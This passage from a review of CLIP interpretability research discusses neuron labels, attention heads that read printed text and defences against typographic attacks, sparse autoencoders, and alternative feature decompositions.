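Most of the pictures failed to fool CLIP, even though it had only two classes to choose between. The success rates are far below those of the typographic attacks, but this experiment is better evidence about neurons because the comparison with random neurons shows that the choice of neurons matters. The evidence is weakest for birds and frogs, where results varied a lot between runs and similar words did almost as well. As with typographic attacks, a new picture changes many neurons at once, so these results support the descriptions of a group of 100 neurons, not of any single neuron.

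### Paths through the pooling layer

Bu and Gandelsman studied the same kind of layer as Goh and colleagues, in a larger model, RN50x16. Its final convolutional layer has 3,072 neurons and its attention-pooling layer has 48 heads. They split each neuron's contribution into 48 parts, one for each head it passes through, which gives about 147,000 neuron-head pairs.

For each neuron, they worked out the single direction in the output space that best captures its contributions across many pictures, and kept only the part along that direction. They then did the same for each pair. Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet changed as follows:

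| What they kept | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Everything | 70.7% |
| One direction per neuron | 66.9% |
| Two directions per neuron | 69.0% |
| Four directions per neuron | 70.0% |
| One direction per neuron-head pair | 70.7% |

The perfect score for pairs is expected because a neuron's contribution through any one head has a fixed direction. A whole neuron's contribution is the sum of 48 of these, in different directions. When the heads attend to different parts of the image, the relative sizes of these contributions change, and so does the direction of their sum.

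The figure for whole neurons is more informative, because Goh and colleagues' approximation gives every neuron a single fixed direction. Restricting neurons to one direction lowers accuracy by 3.8 points in RN50x16 and by 2.9 points in the larger RN50x64, from 73.9% to 71.0%. These drops are modest, but the full approximation presumably lowers accuracy more, since it also ignores how attention changes the size of each neuron's effect.

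Bu and Gandelsman then asked how many components CLIP needs. They ranked the pairs by the size of their largest contributions over 1,000 images, kept a fixed set from the top of the ranking and mean-ablated the rest. When they kept 20% of the pairs, accuracy fell by only about 5 points. Accuracy was nearly 38 points lower when they kept the top 10% of whole neurons than when they kept the top 10% of pairs.

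This doesn't rule out the idea that a few neurons are enough for each class, because Bu and Gandelsman kept one set of components for all 1,000 classes. If each class depended on just three neurons, but the classes between them used 2,000 different ones, keeping only 300 neurons would ruin accuracy on most classes. The good result for pairs doesn't settle whether a few are enough either. Twenty percent of the pairs is about 29,000, and each class could depend on thousands of them.

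A direct test would keep only the k neurons that contribute most to each class's zero-shot score, replace the others with their averages, and measure how accuracy rises with k. Bu and Gandelsman come closest to this in an experiment on segmentation, the task of marking which parts of a picture belong to which class. For each class, they selected the pairs whose directions best matched the class name. The overlap between the marked and true regions averaged 20.0% with 100 pairs per class and 26.2% with 20,000. So a small selection produces most of the overlap, but thousands of weaker pairs still add to it. The results might differ for classification.

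A handful of pairs is enough for some purposes. In a collection of car photographs, Bu and Gandelsman tracked the five pairs that best matched "yellow" and the five that best matched "convertible". The pairs' contributions correlated with the true labels at 0.85 for yellow and 0.71 for convertible.

Splitting neurons by head can also make them more specific. Neuron 624 in RN50x16 responds to butterflies, and its path through head 21 contributes most on pictures of clothing with butterflies on it. But many neuron-head pairs still mix unrelated concepts. Bu and Gandelsman count many more pairs with closely similar top pictures than neurons with closely similar top pictures, but there are 48 times as many pairs as neurons, so the count alone doesn't show that a typical pair's top pictures are more alike than a typical neuron's.

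### The parts of CLIP that read

Typographic attacks depend on CLIP's ability to read. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for the components responsible for this ability in five vision-transformer versions of CLIP. They printed a wrong class name on each picture and fitted linear probes to the class token after every layer, some to predict the object and others to predict the printed word. Information about the object built up gradually, while information about the word was scarce in the early layers and rose sharply in the second half of the network. By the last layer, the probes identified the word more than 99% of the time.

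The researchers looked for the attention heads that bring in this information by adding text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measuring how much of each head's attention went to that area. A few heads stood out, all in the second half of the network. The most extreme head in the smallest model also attended more to the picture on some ordinary ImageNet photographs, which turned out to contain watermarks or copyright notices.

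Hufe and colleagues then switched heads off, starting with those that attended most to text. They skipped any head whose removal didn't help against typographic attacks, and stopped before accuracy on clean pictures fell by a full percentage point. In the smallest model they switched off 8 of the 144 heads, and in no model did they switch off more than 10.1%. This raised accuracy on attacked pictures from a 100-class version of ImageNet by 16.7 to 22.1 points, depending on the model, while accuracy on clean pictures fell by less than 1 point. The same method helped a CLIP model for diagnosing skin cancer. On one test set, misleading text had cut its accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%, and switching off the reading heads raised it to 81.4%.

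Two further results suggest that these heads carry written words to the output. The more the researchers turned the heads' attention away from the picture, the weaker the attacks became. The altered models' accuracy on a word-recognition test also fell by roughly 8 to 30 points.

The heads don't carry all of the information about the text, though. Hufe and colleagues also tried running a text detector on each picture and blurring any text it found. In every model, this worked better than switching off heads. In ViT-G, one of the larger models, accuracy on attacked pictures was 46.7% with no defence, 68.8% with the heads off and 79.6% with the text blurred. Blurring doesn't uncover the parts of the object behind the text, so most of the 11-point difference probably comes from text that still affects the output through other parts of the model when the heads are off.

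Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, found a better way to choose the heads. For each head, they trained a separate network similar to a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites activations as a sum of a few learned features. They then scored the head on how similar the pictures that activate its features are, and on how much those features depend on the patches that contain text. The pictures that activate a feature for mallards look alike, while those that activate a feature for a written word may share nothing except the writing. In the later layers, the two measures largely agree on which heads process text.

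They then turned the chosen heads' attention completely away from the image. The table gives accuracy averaged over five models. The two attack sets, RTA-100 (1,000 photographs) and Disentangling (180), contain photographs with misleading handwritten notes.

| Heads suppressed | Clean pictures | RTA-100 | Disentangling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 55.1% | 45.6% |
| Hufe and colleagues' choice | 81.3% | 66.1% | 63.7% |
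| Chosen by picture similarity | 80.5% | 69.9% | 82.4% |
| Chosen by dependence on text | 81.1% | 70.8% | 75.8% |

The largest gain for a single model was 46.9 points. Liu and colleagues also tried suppressing a head only when its output was stronger than is usual for pictures without text. With the heads chosen by picture similarity, this reduced the loss on clean pictures from 1.0 to 0.2 points but weakened the protection, lowering accuracy on Disentangling from 82.4% to 76.8%.

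In these models, much of the evidence from writing reaches the output through attention heads that can be removed with little effect on object recognition. A multimodal neuron such as 1330, the finance neuron, combines evidence from writing and objects, so removing it would eliminate its response to piggy banks as well as dollar signs. Both teams studied only vision transformers, and their method of switching off heads wouldn't apply directly to RN50x4. The only attention layer in RN50x4 comes after the neurons, so the finance neuron's response to dollar signs must already have formed in the convolutional layers.

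## Whether the neurons mean what their labels say

A sum such as "finance + dolls, toys" explains a class only if the labels are right. Goh and colleagues examined 50 neurons from CLIP's final convolutional layer and judged 38 of them (76%) interpretable. Nine more (18%) were polysemantic, but each thing they responded to made sense by itself. The researchers could not make sense of the remaining three (6%). Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval for the interpretable share runs from 64% to 88%.

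The researchers made these judgements themselves, so the 76% depends on how strict they were. Even if that figure is right, a probe that picked three neurons at random for each class would get three interpretable ones for only about 44% of classes (0.76³), or 26% to 68% given the confidence interval. The true share is probably higher, because a neuron that responds to one kind of object usually helps more in recognising it than one that responds to several unrelated kinds.

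Goh and colleagues call some of the polysemantic neurons "conjoined". Besides the neuron for Philadelphia, the Philippines and Philip, they found one for Christmas and "ass" and one for actors and velociraptors. In each case the words look partly alike, and the neuron also responds to pictures connected with each word. This might be left over from early in training, when CLIP couldn't yet tell the words apart, or it might be a case of superposition. Goh and colleagues haven't ruled out coincidence, since each neuron responds to so many things that some pairs will resemble each other by chance.

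A neuron that responds to unrelated things can make a class's sum look more sensible than it is. The neuron behind the "trash" attack responds to both waste containers and necklaces, and ImageNet has a class for each. If the neuron were labeled only "waste container", the sum for that class would look sensible, but a necklace would also raise the class's score.

### Strong and weak activations

Goh and colleagues checked three neurons (for Donald Trump, mental illness and Africa) across the whole range of activations, not only the strongest. They divided the range into equal bands, from the most negative activation before the ReLU to the most positive, and collected a fixed number of pictures for each band. A person then sorted the pictures into categories without knowing how strongly each one had activated the neuron.

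The Trump neuron did well. Among pictures that activated it by more than 30 standard deviations, over 90% had something to do with Trump.

The Africa neuron, which responds most strongly to the word "Ghana", was less consistent. Its strongest activations came from flags, country names and other national symbols, but its medium activations came mostly from people of African descent. Goh and colleagues suggest that a person's apparent ethnicity is weak evidence of where a picture comes from, while a flag is rarer but much stronger evidence. Medium activations are far more common than strong ones, so the label "Africa" fits the neuron's strongest responses better than its usual ones.

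This method shows how often a strong activation means Trump, but not how often a picture of Trump produces a strong activation. Both matter in a class sum, because a dog neuron that fired only for dogs could still miss half of them, and its weight wouldn't help classify those pictures. Goh and colleagues don't use any of the three neurons to explain ImageNet classes, so it's unclear whether the bird or finance neuron resembles the Trump neuron or the Africa neuron in this respect.

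### Can other people predict what a neuron responds to?

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested this on 767 neurons from nine models, including a CLIP model built on the standard ResNet-50. They collected more than 130,000 responses from paid online workers, and 76,000 of those responses passed their quality checks.

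For each neuron, participants saw nine pictures that activate it strongly and nine that activate it least. They then saw two new pictures and chose the one that activates the neuron more. With photographs as the examples, they were right about 80% of the time in all nine models. Guessing every time would give 50%, and knowing the answer 60% of the time and guessing otherwise would give 80%. Goh and colleagues' 76% is a share of neurons rather than of correct answers, so the two results aren't comparable.

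No model scored better than GoogLeNet, also called Inception v1, which Goh and colleagues contrasted with CLIP. This is disappointing for CLIP, but two features of the test put it at a disadvantage. The pictures were ImageNet photographs, so the test mostly missed CLIP neurons' responses to drawings and writing. Zimmermann and colleagues also chose a layer at random before choosing a neuron from it, so most of the neurons came from layers before the last one, the one that matters here. Later layers were clearly easier to interpret in both CLIP models they tested, so the average probably understates how interpretable the last layer is.

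The results for weaker activations are more worrying. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on the CLIP ResNet-50 and an ordinary ResNet-50, using new pictures from the 99th percentile of each neuron's activations instead of the very top. These pictures activate the neuron more than 99% of ImageNet pictures do, but participants' scores dropped sharply. Scores fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. When the examples were feature visualisations instead of photographs, scores fell close to chance at the 99th percentile.

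Labels based on the pictures that activate a neuron most strongly are a poor guide to the rest, whether or not the harder test is fair. The test could be unfair if a neuron did one thing at full strength and another at medium strength, because the examples would then be misleading. Zimmermann and colleagues argue that the activations taper off smoothly, with no separate peak for the strongest ones, so the neuron should be doing much the same thing throughout. The Africa neuron suggests that this doesn't follow, since its activations could taper off smoothly while the pictures changed from flags to faces.

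### How much the strongest pictures matter

How much weak activations matter depends on how much they affect the model's output. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) measured this effect in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They set one neuron at a time to zero and recorded how much the model's accuracy and error changed on each of the 50,000 validation pictures. They then added up the sizes of these changes, starting with the pictures that activate the neuron most.

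| Pictures, strongest first | Share of effect, last group of layers | Share of effect, all layers |
|---|---|---|
| Top 0.2% (100 pictures) | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| Top 10% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| Top 50% | 84.5% | 77.5% |

In the last group of layers, each of a neuron's top 100 pictures matters about ten times as much as an average picture, but together they account for only 2% of the neuron's effect. A person who labels a neuron from those pictures has therefore seen very little of what it does.

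This seems to conflict with Gandelsman and colleagues' finding that each neuron in a CLIP vision transformer has a significant effect on less than 2% of images. Different measures may partly explain this. Oikarinen and Weng add up the size of every change, so thousands of tiny changes count even if they alter no classifications. They also replace the neuron's activation with zero instead of its average, which removes its usual background activity from every picture. So their figures may exaggerate how much the weak activations matter for deciding the class. Neither study tested RN50x4.

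Their remedy is to describe each neuron as a weighted sum of up to ten concepts, fitted to the neuron's whole range of activations:

$$a_n(x)\approx\sum_j v_{n,j}\,p_j(x)$$

Here p is the probability that picture x contains concept j, which another image-text model can estimate, and v is the concept's weight for neuron n. In a test of how well descriptions predict neurons' activations on new pictures, these descriptions scored more than three times as high as those from earlier methods.

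Putting this formula into the sparse probe gives

$$s_c(x)\approx b_c+\sum_j\Big(\sum_n w_{c,n}\,v_{n,j}\Big)p_j(x)$$

so a class with three neurons becomes a sum of up to 30 concepts. A person could still read that, but it's a good deal messier than "finance + dolls, toys".

### Learned features instead of neurons

If neurons mix concepts, it might be better to look for other units, such as the learned features of a sparse autoencoder. In symbols, the autoencoder approximates a network's activations as

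$$v\approx b+\sum_k f_k\,d_k$$

Here v is the activation vector, each d is the direction of one feature, and f is how active that feature is. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach et al., 2025) trained such autoencoders on ViT-L/14, a large CLIP vision transformer, with about 20 features active per picture.

They scored each unit by the average similarity between pairs of pictures, giving more weight to pairs in which both pictures activate the unit strongly. A unit that responds only to koalas gets a high score. They measured similarity with a separate image model, and tried two different ones. The table shows average scores for CLIP's last layer, with a range for the learned features because the autoencoders varied in design and size.

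| Model that measures similarity | Original units | Learned features |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 (trained on images alone) | 0.0135 | 0.12–0.23 |
| A smaller CLIP model | 0.48 | 0.54–0.62 |

The learned features score higher in both cases, but the first row exaggerates the difference. The original units have nearly identical scores there, with a standard deviation of 0.0002 around 0.0135. This is probably because they are almost always somewhat active, so every picture counts and the score is close to the similarity of two randomly chosen pictures. *Sparse CLIP* (Qin, Venhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a baseline of 0.485 for ImageNet pictures using a CLIP model, almost exactly what the original units score in the second row. The score is therefore evidence that the original units aren't selective overall, but it is little evidence about their strongest pictures.

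Pach and colleagues also asked people which of two sets of top pictures looked more focused on one thing. People's answers agreed with the score 79% of the time overall, but only 56% of the time when the two sets' scores differed by less than 0.1, and 66% when they differed by 0.1 to 0.2. The average scores of the original units and the learned features also differ by roughly 0.1 to 0.2.

More importantly, these original units are the numbers that the transformer passes between layers or outputs at the end, not neurons in Goh and colleagues' sense. They have no ReLU to set a natural zero. A fairer test of the ImageNet sums would be to train an autoencoder on RN50x4's 2,560 neurons, then score the neurons and the autoencoder's features on the same pictures.

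Learned features, however, lose some of the information in CLIP's activations. In the last layer, Pach and colleagues' main autoencoders reproduced only about 67% to 79% of the variation in those activations. Allowing just one active feature per picture raised the average score to 0.37 but reduced the share reproduced to 31%. An explanation based on learned features therefore leaves out part of what CLIP computes, whereas the neurons' activations are exactly what the next layer receives. The lost information also affects accuracy. In a comparison by Qin and colleagues, passing a smaller CLIP model's activations through an autoencoder lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 68.8% to 67.5%.

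Labels for learned features can mislead in the same way as labels for neurons. Ro, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, point out that a feature labelled "dog" might respond to the whole animal or only to the texture of fur. Its top pictures might not reveal which, since they would show dogs in either case. To tell such features apart, the researchers shift the edges of a picture by one patch and check whether the feature stays active in the same place. Features that do tend to depend on local details, while those that become active elsewhere depend more on the picture as a whole.

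### Training CLIP to be sparse

Qin and colleagues avoid the autoencoder by training a new CLIP model whose output is already sparse. They made two main changes to the usual training:

1. They increased the output from 768 numbers to 55,296.
2. They added a ReLU at the end of both the image encoder and the text encoder, so that no number can be negative.

Less than 1% of the sparse model's features are active at a time. Its accuracy on ImageNet is 77.1%, compared with 78.0% for an ordinary CLIP model trained on the same data, but its average over six classification tests is slightly higher (75.6% against 75.1%). It is somewhat worse at matching pictures with full captions, possibly because it concentrates on the main object.

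The two sparse models score 0.549 and 0.559 on a similar measure of how alike a feature's pictures are, while two existing autoencoders for CLIP score about 0.52. The baseline is 0.485, so the sparse models improve on it by roughly twice as much. Most features also respond to both pictures and text, so Qin and colleagues can name a feature by finding the words that activate it most in the text encoder. The labels are still approximate. A "British" feature responds to currency, buildings and food, and its top words are mostly names of cities. Another feature mixes dog roses with rose hips.

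This design suits the idea of a class as a sum particularly well. Before dividing by the vectors' lengths, the similarity between a picture u and a class name v is

$$u\cdot v=\sum_k u_k v_k,\qquad u_k\ge 0,\; v_k\ge 0$$

Every nonzero term comes from a feature that both the picture and the name activate, and nothing is subtracted. One could therefore read a class's sum directly from the model, without fitting a probe. The sum would probably have many more than three terms, since an ImageNet picture activates about 340 to 470 features on average. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that their findings about these sparse models don't carry over directly to existing CLIP models such as RN50x4.

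### Splitting a neuron into parts

Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, keep the trained network and split its mixed neurons. Their method assumes that when a neuron responds to two unrelated things, different neurons in the previous layer are responsible. For each neuron it works as follows:

1. Find the image regions that activate the neuron most.
2. For each region, calculate how much every neuron in the previous layer contributes.
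3. Group the regions with similar contributions, without deciding the number of groups in advance.
4. Replace the neuron with one subunit per group and divide the original incoming weights among the subunits.

The subunits' weights add up to the original weights, so their activations add up to the neuron's value before the ReLU or similar function. Nothing is lost, unlike with an autoencoder. Bağcı and colleagues ran their main test on DINOv2. Here are the results for the original units, their method and two of the autoencoders they compared it with:

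| Units | Similarity of top pictures | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original units | 36.2 | 84.3% |
| JumpReLU autoencoder | 22.6 | 84.3% |
| Matching Pursuit autoencoder | 56.9 | 82.9% |
| DUNE | 64.9 | 84.3% |

The autoencoder that preserved accuracy had less coherent features than the original network, while the one with the most coherent features lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. DUNE avoided this trade-off. It also scored 34.1, compared with 10.5 for the original units, on a test adapted from Oikarinen and Weng. The test measures how well a single concept predicts a unit's activation across all the pictures, including those that activate it weakly.

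Splitting the finance neuron this way could help show which concepts make up the "piggy bank" class. If one subunit responded to piggy banks and others to coins and dollar signs, one could check which of them raises the class's score. The method works on the kind of convolution that ends each of RN50x4's residual blocks, but the block also adds its input before the ReLU, and that input would need separate treatment. Subunits would also make a class's sum longer and harder to read, because different neurons can produce subunits for the same concept and a subunit can be negative.

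### The case for keeping neurons

Goh and colleagues found individual neurons easier to interpret than random directions in the same layer, though this was an impression, not a measurement. One reason to expect this is that the ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which makes training more likely to line up concepts with individual neurons. Researchers call this a privileged basis.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of units that lets Llama 3.1 8B, a language model, choose between verb forms such as "is" and "are" when all other units are fixed at their averages. Earlier comparisons had often used the output of each neuron block, where the neurons' contributions are already mixed together. Using the neurons' own activations instead made the sets about 100 times smaller. With a better method for ranking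 neurons as well, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's behaviour almost perfectly, about as few as with autoencoder features.

This strengthens the objection to Pach and colleagues' comparison, because their original units also lack a privileged basis. RN50x4's neurons come straight after a ReLU, so they are closer to the units that did well in Llama. However, Arora and colleagues tested only language models, and using 200 neurons to choose between two verb forms is very different from using three to identify one class among 1,000.

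The "social security" example in Gurnee and colleagues' work shows that a small set of neurons can be sufficient without each neuron having a single meaning. The CLIP neuron that mixes boats with cars is in the same position in its network as the neurons that Arora and colleagues defend in theirs, so a privileged basis doesn't guarantee clean labels. Training can do more to encourage neurons with clear meanings. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes language models with most of their weights fixed at zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. The neurons in these models often match natural concepts, but making the weights sparser reduces the models' capabilities.
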